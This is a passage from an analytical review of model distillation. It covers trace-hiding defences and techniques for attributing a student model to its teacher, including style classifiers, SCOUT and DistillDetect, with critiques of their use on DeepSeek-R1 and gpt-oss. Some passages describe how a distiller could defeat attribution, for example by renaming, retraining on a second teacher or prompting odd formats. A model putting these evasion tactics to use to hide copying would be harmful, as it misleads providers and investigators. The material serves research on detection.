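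| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

The defence appears to work against the Qwen student before RL but not afterwards, unless it is strong enough to ruin the teacher's performance. When the defence lowered the teacher's performance by 30%, the student trained on the resulting traces was 7.3 points behind before RL and 0.7 points ahead afterwards.

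The experiment can't show whether the defence would protect traces that the student really needed, although Javaheri and colleagues treat it as a defence that RL has broken. RL brought the student to about 40% whatever it had read before, provided that the text wasn't complete rubbish. In the first row, the same Qwen model reached 40.3% with RL and no distillation, so the unaltered traces added only 0.3 points by the end. Differences this small mean little, because distillation followed by RL gave 41.6% in a nearly identical experiment elsewhere in the paper, a full point higher than in this one.

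The Llama student is more informative because unaltered traces did help it. After RL, it scored 3.6 points higher if it had first been trained on them than with RL alone. The defence survived RL in this case. The gap between students trained on unaltered traces and those trained on traces that lowered the teacher's performance by 30% grew from 4.5 points before RL to 6.5 after it, and students trained on either kind of altered trace ended up below the one trained with RL alone. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may simply be the effect of a worse teacher, but they concede that the method can sometimes work. Their title, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, is too strong for this part of their evidence.

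Their practical objection to the method is more convincing. Settings that reduced the teacher's performance by less than 10% did not noticeably harm the Llama student, even before RL. A provider is unlikely to make its product 10% worse for every paying customer to inconvenience a few rivals.

They also found that the summaries which current APIs return contain enough information to help a student.

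### Delay or prevention

None of these experiments approaches the scale of the disputed campaigns. In the tests of altered traces, the teachers had at most 12 billion weights and the students trained with RL at most 3 billion, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Nearly all the tests used mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. It isn't clear whether altering traces would work better or worse at a larger scale. Ma and colleagues found that rewritten traces harmed more capable students more. But a more capable student also needs less help from a teacher, and its developer has more money to spend on cleaning the data.

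Javaheri and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that any change to individual responses can prevent distillation. A mathematician who asks for a proof and a laboratory that collects proofs as training data want the same text. If the provider leaves out steps, the proof is less useful to both, and the mathematician can switch to a competitor. This argument applies to models of any size, but it is weaker for hidden traces than for altered answers, because many customers need only a correct answer.

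Events after September 2024 suggest that hiding reasoning traces makes copying more expensive and causes some delay. It blocks the cheapest method, which is to fine-tune directly on traces from the API, as the s1 team did. The block is incomplete, since Anthropic admits that some laboratories obtained traces it had meant to hide. Hiding traces also doesn't stop a well-funded laboratory from developing a similar ability another way, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero by January 2025.

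Once DeepSeek published R1, anyone could generate long reasoning traces with an open-weight model, and the s1 team switched to R1's traces. Hiding a closed model's traces therefore protects only what another model could learn from them but not from the best open model's traces. Nobody has measured how much that is, or how many months a provider gains by hiding its traces.

Refusing to answer can work better. Anthropic keeps Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and according to Javaheri and colleagues, this reportedly stopped a rival that wanted to distil those skills. Refusal leaves the distiller with no answers to train on, but it also withholds them from honest customers, so it is practical only for a few dangerous subjects.

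## Identifying the teacher from a model's text

Access records rarely show whether a laboratory trained on the answers it collected. Text written by the student model might show this, because fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce its teacher's text word by word.

### Models that give the wrong name

Some models not made by OpenAI answer "I am ChatGPT" when a user asks what they are. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

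Distillation could cause this, because a student copies its teacher's name along with everything else, but so could ordinary web data. A base model learns which words usually follow "I am an AI assistant called", and on the web the next word is very often "ChatGPT". The developer has to train the model to give a different name, and may not do so thoroughly. DeepSeek concedes that the web pages in its training data contained many OpenAI answers. Such text is now common, and *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere* describes finding it in articles, comment sections and even video scripts.

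A model that gives the right name may still have been distilled from another. A distiller can remove "ChatGPT" from its data with a search-and-replace, and a company that offers a model can put a hidden instruction before each conversation telling the model what name to give. With such an instruction, every model that Tian tested as a stand-in claimed to be the model it was replacing. Tian calls these self-reports "useless in either direction". That seems right for ChatGPT. A model that calls itself Claude is slightly more suspicious, because the web presumably contains less of Claude's text, but the name is still poor evidence.

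### How much of a teacher's style a student keeps

A model's style is harder to remove from its text than its name. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 others. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

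Much of the difference between models' texts is in their choice of words. A classifier was still 88.9% accurate when the words of every response were put in random order. Accuracy was 91.4% when another model paraphrased the responses and 58.1% when it summarised them.

Sun and colleagues also showed that a student inherits this style. They fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

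A distilled student doesn't imitate its teacher perfectly. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish each of three students from its teacher, with accuracies of about 75%, 78% and 99.6%. A suspect model can therefore write differently from a candidate teacher and still be its student.

It is also easy to identify the wrong teacher. Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4 to their five models, left out one model at a time, and had a classifier assign its responses to one of the others. The classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT and 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's to Phi-4, even though ChatGPT was also an option. Phi-4 is a very unlikely teacher for V3 because the two came out in the same month. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 on a lot of model-written text, and the two models may have picked up a similar style from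 similar sources. The classifier also couldn't answer "none of these".

### The style comparisons of DeepSeek-R1

Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran the best-known style test of R1 (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025, *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*). It trained three differently designed classifiers on text from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI families and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. On 200,000 test texts from those families, the false-positive rate was 0.04%, and the classifiers disagreed on about 1%.

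They then sent 13,000 prompts to models outside the four families. The classifiers disagreed on 99.3% of Phi-4's texts and on all of Grok-1's. Copyleaks' *Empowering Originality* advertises a "74.2% stylistic overlap" between R1 and OpenAI's model. Aimuengheuwa (2025) explains in *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI's Model?* that this is the share of R1's outputs with OpenAI's stylistic fingerprint.

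Chance can't explain a figure that high, so R1's answers did resemble OpenAI's. But the two models that produced no match are weaker controls than they look. xAI released Grok-1 as a base model without training it for dialogue, so it was unlikely to write like any company's assistant. Phi-4 was trained on a great deal of model-written text, and Sun and colleagues' classifier assigned most of its responses to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Copyleaks' classifiers found almost no match in Phi-4's responses, so they may not reliably detect training on another model's outputs.

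The test also doesn't show how the resemblance arose. The prompts came from general collections of chatbot instructions, so they mostly drew ordinary answers from R1. OpenAI's style could have reached those answers through the web pages in V3-Base's training data, or through the older V3 data that DeepSeek used for some of R1's fine-tuning. Neither route requires copying o1's reasoning, so the 74.2% result is compatible with DeepSeek's denial.

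Sam Paech, who publishes profiles of models' creative writing on EQ-Bench, compares models by collecting fiction from each and listing the words and phrases it uses unusually often. *Using Slop Forensics to Determine Model Ancestry* (2025) describes his result for R1-0528, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. The original R1 had looked most like OpenAI's models, while the new version looked more like Google's Gemini. Paech inferred that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini for its synthetic training data.

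A change between versions is more informative than a single resemblance. If DeepSeek built both versions on the same base model, the web text in that base can't explain the shift, so the cause must lie in later training. That cause could be text from a data vendor, or RL with a scorer that happened to favour Gemini-like prose. A comparison of fiction is also weak evidence of where a model learned its mathematics.

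### From words to grammar

Word counts depend heavily on a text's topic, and grammar depends on it less. Two unrelated models that explain the same recipe will share many words. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) showed that model families differ in how often they use each part of speech, while models of different sizes within a family mostly use them at similar rates.

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from part-of-speech patterns in the student's text. They replaced each word with a tag for its part of speech, so that "The train left the station" becomes article, noun, verb, article, noun. They then found the 50 most common sequences of four tags in the teachers' text, trained a classifier on which sequences each teacher tended to produce, and applied it to the students' responses.

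The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the teachers were five open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Across seven datasets, the classifier picked the right teacher for 51% to 71% of the responses, compared with 20% for guessing. Using sequences of words gave lower accuracy on six of the datasets and slightly higher on the seventh. Measuring how similar the student's text was to each teacher's did barely better than chance.

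These students had no further training after distillation, and the classifier always had to pick one of the five teachers. In a real dispute, the suspect model has usually gone through more training, and its teacher may not be among the candidates.

### How SCOUT works

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method for this harder case. The investigator sends the same N prompts to the suspected student S and to K candidate teachers, and needs only the text they return.

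SCOUT tags the first 2,000 characters of each response and counts every sequence of three, four or five tags. φ(M(x)) is the resulting list of counts for model M and prompt x. A candidate's profile, Φ(T_k), is the average of its lists over all prompts. A single response contains many accidental patterns, and averaging leaves the ones that recur.

Some sequences are common in everybody's writing and say nothing about who wrote a text. To find them, SCOUT converts the profiles to shares and, for each sequence, divides the standard deviation of its share across candidates by the mean share. It drops the 15% of sequences with the lowest values. It then measures how far each response is from each profile:

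δᵢ(M, T_k) = 1 − cos(φ(M(xᵢ)), Φ(T_k))

The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they share no sequences, so a small distance means similar grammar.

These distances aren't yet comparable, because some candidates write in a way that most models resemble. SCOUT therefore treats the other candidates as if they were suspects too. It computes μᵢ(T_k), their average distance from T_k on prompt i, and σ(T_k), the standard deviation of their distances over all prompts. The student's final score is

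Z(S, T_k) = (1/N) Σᵢ [δᵢ(S, T_k) − μᵢ(T_k)] / σ(T_k)

The candidate with the lowest score is the suspected teacher. If the two lowest scores differ by less than a threshold, SCOUT identifies no teacher.

Here is an example with invented counts for one prompt and three candidates. To keep it short, we assume each candidate's response has exactly the counts in its profile.

| Tag sequence | Example | A | B | C | Student |
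|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, pronoun, verb | "Let me try" | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Two hash marks, noun | "## Step" | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Adverb, noun, colon | "Thus answer:" | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Article, noun, preposition | "the number of" | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three candidates use the last sequence equally often, so the filter removes it. The other three rows give these results:

| Candidate | Student's distance | Other candidates' average distance | Standard deviation | Score |
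|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.202 | 0.595 | 0.141 | −2.79 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.251 | 0.203 | −0.94 |
| C | 0.210 | 0.392 | 0.344 | −0.53 |

The student is closest to B by raw distance, but C is even closer to B, so closeness to B is not unusual among these models. The student is also much closer to A than B or C is, and both of them are far from A. The scores therefore favor A, with a gap of 1.85. SCOUT would name A at a threshold of 1 and abstain at a threshold of 2.

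A model's writing habits are sometimes easy to recognise. Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B often writes "let me" followed by a verb, and Llama 3.3 numbers its steps under headings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b tends to leave out subjects and articles, as in "Need third".

### Twelve descendants of R1

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on models whose history is public. DeepSeek distilled R1 into two Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and other groups trained those further and released twelve descendants. The pool of candidate teachers contained R1 and nine other models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers used four sets of 200 prompts, two on mathematics and two of conversation.

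The table shows how many of the twelve descendants each text-only method assigned to R1. In the last two rows, a language model read the responses and named the most likely teacher.

| Method | Mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) | Mathematics (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' grammar classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
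| Mistral model as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar model as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

SCOUT also identified R1 as the teacher of both of DeepSeek's distilled models, but not of the Qwen base models they came from. With only five conversation prompts from Dolly, it was right about an average of 11.7 of the twelve descendants.

Most of the improvement on conversation came from the calibration. When Jang and colleagues used the raw distances instead, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of only two descendants on OASST1 and one on Dolly. The results are also sensitive to how many sequences the filter drops. On OASST1, SCOUT got all twelve right when it dropped 10% or 15% of the sequences, but only five at 5% and one at 25%. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout and call the range from 10% to 15% stable. That range is narrow, and an investigator who doesn't know the answer in advance couldn't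 tell whether the same setting suits a different set of models.

The result for the Qwen base models is also less reassuring than it sounds, because SCOUT wasn't allowed to abstain in this test. It could clear them of learning from R1 only by naming one of the other nine candidates, so an investigator who trusted that answer would have accused someone else.

A separate test of abstention used two groups of 19 small students with known teachers and no training after distillation. When the teacher was among four candidates, SCOUT identified it correctly for 18 students in the mathematics group and 15 in the conversation group. When the teacher was removed from the candidates, SCOUT did not name a teacher for any student. This is a good result, but zero errors among 19 students is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. Nobody has shown that abstention works as well on models that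 were trained extensively after distillation.

### Style after reinforcement learning

Ten of the twelve descendants had gone through only RL or self-play since their distillation. The other two had trained on more R1 text, so they can't show whether the original signature lasted.

Jang and colleagues also followed thirteen series of public checkpoints, covering five different teachers. In every series, the student's grammar moved closer to the teacher's during distillation, relative to the other candidates. It was still closer than before distillation at every later checkpoint, including those after RL and preference training.

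A plausible reason the teacher's style survived RL in these tests is that the model trains on its own attempts, and a program that checks only the final answer doesn't reward one sentence structure over another. The model can get better at mathematics while still writing like its teacher. RL with a scorer that judges style could have a larger effect. The models tested had at most 32 billion weights, and frontier developers probably run much more RL on their models.

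### How the signature can mislead

The method can identify a teacher only if the investigator included it among the candidates. It also has trouble distinguishing a teacher from other models that learned from it. Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on seven models that had learned from R1's text. With the usual ten candidates, it identified R1 as the teacher of all seven. When they added the other six models to the candidates, it identified R1 for only one. So when SCOUT identifies R1, the actual teacher may be another model that learned from R1. The same problem would arise with successive versions of Claude or GPT.

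Training a student on a second teacher's responses can hide the first teacher. Jang and colleagues took students from one teacher and fine-tuned them on 800 responses from another. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 29 of 36 cases after a tenth of that text, and in all 36 after a quarter. In a similar experiment with 1,000 responses, they removed the new teacher from the candidate pool at the end to test whether SCOUT could still identify the original. It did so in 6 of 18 cases, the rate expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

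Switching to a weaker teacher lowered the students' median GSM8K score by 10.5 points, while switching to one at least as strong raised it by 14.3. A laboratory with its own good model could therefore finish with a round of training on that model's text and lose little accuracy. The students were small and had learned from only about 1,000 responses in the first round, so a model distilled on millions might need a much longer second round.

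If two training histories are equally likely beforehand and produce models whose text differs by a total variation distance d, no test of the text can tell them apart with an accuracy above (1 + d)/2. The distance is 0 if the models write identically and 1 if their outputs never overlap. When d is 0, no test does better than chance. A test that abstains from naming a teacher therefore doesn't show that the model had none, because later training may have replaced the teacher's style.

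R1 is also easier to identify as a teacher than a closed model, because investigators can collect its full reasoning traces, the same kind of text its students learned from. If a laboratory trained on hidden traces from Claude, only Anthropic could build a profile from the matching text. Closed models can also become unavailable. Jang and colleagues wanted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their conversation pool, but the service they used no longer offered it, so they used Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

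Investigators should also collect the text in fresh conversations. Tian found that a model that continues another model's conversation takes on some of that model's style. When DeepSeek's model took over from Claude Sonnet after four turns, a classifier's success at recognising that the reply wasn't Claude's fell from 97% to 72%. A suspect model tested in a conversation that already contains Claude's answers may therefore write like Claude even if it wasn't distilled from Claude.

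Calibration corrects for a candidate that all models resemble, but generally not when one suspect already resembled one candidate before any distillation. If V3-Base picked up OpenAI's style from the web, SCOUT could identify an OpenAI model as the teacher whether or not DeepSeek later distilled one. To tell whether distillation caused the resemblance, an investigator would need a version of the suspect from before the alleged distillation, which its developer may never have released.

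## Identifying the teacher from a model's token probabilities

DistillDetect, a test that Rawat and colleagues published in July 2026, compares the suspect model with a reference checkpoint, a version of the same model saved before the alleged distillation. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text makes that text more probable under the student. If the suspect was distilled from a particular teacher, that teacher's answers should therefore be more probable under the suspect than under the checkpoint, and the increase should be larger than for other models' answers.

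### How the score works

An investigator sends about 200 prompts to each candidate teacher and cuts every response to 2,048 tokens. The suspect S and the reference R then process these responses without writing anything themselves. At each position, the investigator records the probability that each model gives to the token that actually comes next. For a prompt x and a response y, ℓ is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is the fine-tuning loss divided by the number of tokens. The response's score is

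f = −(ℓ_S − ℓ_R)

The score is positive if the response is more probable under the suspect than under the reference. The candidate whose responses have the highest average score is the suspected teacher.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The last column converts each ℓ into a typical probability per token, e^(−ℓ).

| Candidate | ℓ_R | ℓ_S | Score | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
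| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 55%, rising to 58% |
| B | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 33%, rising to 45% |

B is the likelier teacher because its text became much more probable between the two versions. The suspect gives A's text the higher probability, so anyone who looked only at the suspect would choose A. But A's text was already easy to predict before the alleged distillation, perhaps because A writes short, conventional sentences.

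Rawat and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. When they used raw probability to choose among four possible teachers, they identified the right one for only 2 of 19 students, which is worse than guessing.

The investigator needs only text from the candidate teachers, so Claude or o1 can be among them. For the suspect and the reference, the investigator must obtain the probabilities they assign to text that neither of them wrote. Rawat and colleagues call this black-box access, but in practice it usually requires the weights of both models. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, which makes those models easier to test than the closed American ones.

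*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a way to use probabilities without the suspect's weights. The method uses a separately trained model to estimate how probable a text would be if GPT, Claude or Gemini had written it. It attributed two students of GPT to the GPT family, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. But it has no reference checkpoint, so it can't distinguish distillation from a resemblance the student already had.

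### Tests on students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion weights, on about 1,000 responses from each of three teachers: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. They used two sets of mathematics prompts to produce 24 students and kept the 19 that had improved on their starting models. They also included Google's Gemma-3-27B among the candidate teachers, although it had taught none of the students.

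DistillDetect identified the right teacher for all 19 students, using prompts from the set that the student had not trained on. It also got all 19 right with programming prompts. Counting shared word sequences identified 9 of the 19.

The signal appeared after very little training. In a separate test, Rawat and colleagues saved one student's weights every 16 examples, and the right teacher ranked first by 32 examples, whichever of the three teachers they used. A laboratory is therefore unlikely to escape the test just by using a small dataset. Later training could weaken the signal, but these students were not trained further.

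Rawat and colleagues also tested seven public models that had learned from R1's reasoning traces. Six were DeepSeek's own distilled models, and the seventh was s1.1, the version of s1 trained on R1's text. The ten candidate teachers included R1, o1, o3 and several versions of Claude. R1 ranked first for all seven students, even though the researchers did not know all the prompts and filters DeepSeek had used.

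DistillDetect did worse when the teacher had written in an unusual format. Rawat and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B to follow a special template for mathematical reasoning and distilled four students from the results. DistillDetect identified Llama as the teacher of only two. The researchers then showed each candidate a few of the student's answers before asking for its own, so that the candidates would write in a similar style. With this change, DistillDetect identified the teacher of three of the four. A distiller could easily ask a teacher for an odd format to make detection harder.

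### Hidden traces

The seven public models were trained on R1's full traces. When Rawat and colleagues withheld those traces and scored only R1's final answers, DistillDetect didn't identify R1 as the teacher of any of them. R1 won 0.5% of the underlying comparisons, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random among ten candidates.

A result that far below chance suggests that the answers put R1 at a disadvantage rather than just being uninformative. R1's students had learned to begin with thousands of words of reasoning, so they gave a low probability to a response that went straight to the answer. Other reasoning models among the candidates, such as gpt-oss-120b, apparently kept their traces. Rawat and colleagues don't report what happens when every candidate loses its trace, which would be a fairer comparison.

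A teacher's answers can identify it if the student was trained on them. Llama-3.3-70B writes no separate reasoning trace, but DistillDetect still correctly identified it as the teacher of all seven of its students in the main experiment. Identification seems to depend on whether the investigator can collect the same kind of text that the distiller used.

Whether the test can identify a closed teacher depends on what text the distiller trained on. If a laboratory trained on the summaries and answers that Claude's API returns, an investigator can buy the same kind of text, and the test has a reasonable chance of working. If the laboratory obtained hidden traces, Claude would probably rank too low, and an open-weight model with visible traces might come first. A low rank for a closed model is therefore very weak evidence that it was not the teacher.

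### From naming a teacher to making an accusation

In all these tests the true teacher was among the candidates, and DistillDetect only had to pick it out. *Knowledge Distillation Detection* (2025) points out that choosing among candidates avoids the need to calibrate an absolute threshold. But an investigator who wants to accuse a company needs one, because one candidate always ranks first, even if none was the teacher.

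DistillDetect uses the margin between the two candidates with the highest average scores. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for this margin using students whose teachers they knew. They count a teacher as detected only if the same candidate ranks first on two sets of prompts and the margin significantly exceeds the threshold on both.

They then removed the true teacher from the candidates to see how often the test named a wrong one. They calibrated the test's threshold once on other students, including some with the same teacher as the suspect, and once only on students of different teachers.

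| True teacher | Students | True teacher detected | Wrong teacher named, same teacher in calibration | Wrong teacher named, teacher new to calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The size of the margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Llama's seven students had small margins, and the test missed six of them for that reason. When the calibration included Llama's students but none of gpt-oss-120b's, the threshold was too low for the larger margins of gpt-oss-120b's students. A student trained on one model's traces may also give higher probabilities to another model's traces. With gpt-oss-120b removed, Qwen3-8B was the only remaining candidate that wrote traces, which may be why a wrong candidate stood out so clearly.

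Suppose an investigator tests 100 distilled models, and the true teacher is among the candidates for only ten of them. If the calibration had not included those teachers, the investigator would correctly accuse about 7 teachers (10 × 13/19) and wrongly accuse about 24 (90 × 5/19), so more than three quarters of the accusations would be false. With the better calibration, the observed rate of false accusations is zero, but with a sample of 19 the true rate could still be about 15%, which would mean about 13 wrong accusations and 7 right ones.

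Jang and colleagues got worse results when they ran DistillDetect on 19 students of the same design. It detected the true teacher for 11 of them. With the true teacher removed, it named a wrong teacher for 3 students under the better calibration and for 10 under the other. At the higher error rate, the 100 models would yield about 6 correct accusations and 47 wrong ones. Jang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, SCOUT, but they used DistillDetect's own threshold and significance procedures.

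Calibration also matters for the public models. A single threshold fitted to the 19 controlled students gave the right decision in 85.5% of cases for those students, but in only 53.6% for the seven public models. After Rawat and colleagues refitted the threshold on other students of R1, the test detected R1 for six of the seven and identified no teacher when they removed R1. It missed s1.1, the public model trained on a small dataset. On the s1 questions, the margin for s1.1 was well above the threshold, but partly because the model had trained on those questions. On the other set, the margin was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176.

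None of these error rates covers a model trained without a teacher, because in every test with the true teacher removed, the suspect had still learned from some other model's text.

### What the p-values measure

Rawat and colleagues report detection p-values below 10⁻²⁰ for the students of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. The calculation treats the prompts as a random sample, so a value this small means different prompts would almost certainly also give a margin above the threshold. It doesn't measure how often a model with a different history would produce the same margin, so it would be a serious mistake to present it in court as the chance of a false accusation.

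Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, estimated that rate directly for one small teacher and student. They fine-tuned 100 copies of a 3-billion-weight Llama model, which they call shadow models. Fifty were trained on reasoning by Qwen2.5-7B (the distilled group) and 50 on reference answers to the same questions (the independent group). For each of 500 questions, they measured how well a copy predicted the teacher's reasoning and calculated which group the result more closely resembled.

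A single question told them very little. A distilled copy's result exceeded an independent copy's only about two times in three. When they added up the evidence from all 500 questions, the two groups separated completely. The suspect's p-value is

p = (1 + n) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of independent copies and n is how many of them match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does. With 50 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 independent copies, which is practical for a small Llama model but not for a frontier model.

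This is a much better basis for an accusation because the comparison is with other models, not just other prompts. But Chen and Du's experiment makes the task easy. The suspects had the same base model and training procedure as the shadow models, and the 500 questions came from the data used to train them. The independent copies also learned only from reference answers, not from another reasoning model's traces, so the experiment can't show whether the test would distinguish a student of Qwen from a student of R1.

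A provider could supply the questions from its logs if it had already identified the distiller's accounts. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests another use for such logs. A distilled model tends to generate tokens with probabilities near 1 when it answers questions from its training data, and more low-probability tokens when it answers new ones. Anthropic could put questions from Alibaba's alleged accounts to a published Qwen model, along with similar questions that nobody had sent to Claude. If Qwen's token probabilities were unusually high only on the first set, that would suggest that Alibaba had trained the model on those questions, but it would not show that Claude had written the answers.

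### Finding a clean reference

DistillDetect also depends on choosing the right earlier version of the student as a reference. Rawat and colleagues tried different references for students they had built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained on gpt-oss-120b's text. The test always identified the teacher when the reference was the student's exact starting model or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and larger relative. It always failed with the base versions of those two models, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. The difference between the student and a base model included Meta's instruction training as well as the distillation.

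A reference from too late in training causes a different failure. Jang and colleagues applied DistillDetect to the twelve descendants of R1 on which they had tested SCOUT. With the original Qwen models as references, DistillDetect identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve on both sets of mathematics prompts. With DeepSeek's distilled versions as references, it did so for only three on each set. Those references had already learned from R1, so most of R1's influence cancelled out and the score mainly reflected the later training. If a developer publishes only versions from after the distillation, an investigator may wrongly clear the developer.

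Even with a clean reference, DistillDetect identified R1 as the teacher of none of the twelve models on one set of ordinary conversation prompts and of only four on the other. This may be because DeepSeek's training data consisted largely of reasoning problems, but that can't be the whole explanation, since SCOUT found R1's grammar in all twelve.

A clean reference helped more when the candidates included other models trained on R1's text. DistillDetect still chose R1 for six of seven students, and SCOUT for one. Later training on a second teacher's text caused errors in DistillDetect much as it did in SCOUT. After a full second round, DistillDetect chose the new teacher for 14 of 18 students.

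### QwQ-32B, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1

Rawat and colleagues also applied DistillDetect to models whose training history is disputed or unknown. They call these results preliminary and don't draw definitive conclusions from them, partly because the models may have had several teachers and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, and gifts from OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI and Apple supported the work. These ties are a modest reason for caution about the controlled experiments, where the researchers knew which model was the teacher and published their code. They matter more for DeepSeek-R1, because OpenAI is a party to that dispute and nobody can check the result against a known teacher.

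The result for Alibaba's QwQ-32B is the most believable. Alibaba released a preview in November 2024 and the full model in March 2025, and R1 came out between the two. With the preview as the reference, R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts by a wide margin. Alibaba may have trained the full model on R1's traces, which R1's licence allowed, but its own RL could also have moved the model towards a similar way of reasoning.

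OpenAI's gpt-oss models have no suitable predecessor with public weights, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, as the reference. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as likely teachers, which would imply that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. They suggest that all these models may share some influence from o1, which ranked low itself but was tested without its hidden traces. The poor reference is a simpler explanation. GPT-2 XL predates reasoning models, so text full of "wait" and second attempts would be far more probable under almost any modern reasoning model than under GPT-2 XL, whoever had trained the newer model.

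The same problem affects the test of DeepSeek-R1. Rawat and colleagues used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and far smaller model, as the reference. They found o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the ranking and concluded that one of them might have influenced R1. But the score also reflects every other change between the two DeepSeek models, including the effect of web pages with OpenAI's answers, which DeepSeek admits were in V3-Base's training data. V3-Base, whose weights are public, would have been a much better reference. R1 started from it, so the influence of those pages would largely have cancelled out.

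### The unusual characters in o1's text

A second test produced a more striking result for R1. OpenAI's o1 often uses characters outside ASCII, a basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. Rawat and colleagues collected o1's responses to 100 prompts and made a second version in which a code replaced each unusual character, so that a bullet point became "\u2022". They scored both versions in the usual way. The gap between them is

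gap = f(original) − f(coded)

A student that has learned o1's characters should have a positive gap, because training raised the probability of the original version more than that of the coded version.

| Model | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's text | Their own starting models | +0.057 to +0.073 |
| Nine Llama and Gemma models, as controls | Earlier models of the same family | −0.073 to +0.037 |
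| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | +0.937 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-2 XL | +0.831 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +0.321 |

R1's gap is about 13 to 16 times as large as those of students that certainly learned from o1. Those students trained on only 1,000 questions, so a model with far more o1 text in its data might have a larger gap. But a large gap can also result from using a reference model that is very different from the model being tested. If the reference is an old, small model that is especially bad at predicting unusual characters, almost any better model will outperform it by more on the original version than on the coded one.

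The gap for gpt-oss-120b depends heavily on the reference model. When Rawat and colleagues replaced GPT-2 XL with gpt-oss-20b as the reference, the gap fell by more than 60%, to 0.321, which is still more than four times the largest gap among the students trained on o1. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models together and presumably trained them on similar data, so one is unlikely to have learned much more from o1 than the other. A large gap can evidently arise for reasons other than learning from o1.

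None of the nine controls had a reference as distant as R1's, so they don't rule this explanation out. The distant reference probably accounts for much of R1's gap, but we can't tell how much from the published results. It would help to measure R1 against V3-Base, and a Llama model against a reference as old and small as DeepSeek-MoE-16B. If R1 kept a large gap in the first test and Llama had none in the second, that would be evidence that R1 had trained on text like o1's. It still wouldn't contradict DeepSeek's denial that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, because such characters could also come from o1's visible summaries and answers.

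### Tracing individual sentences

DistillDetect scores each candidate model as a whole. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way to trace individual sentences in a distilled student's answers. The method calculates each sentence's probability under the teacher, the student before distillation, and the student after distillation. It uses the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities so that long sentences don't automatically score lower.

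They sort the sentences into four types. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate them.

| Type of sentence | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Student | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Boosted | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

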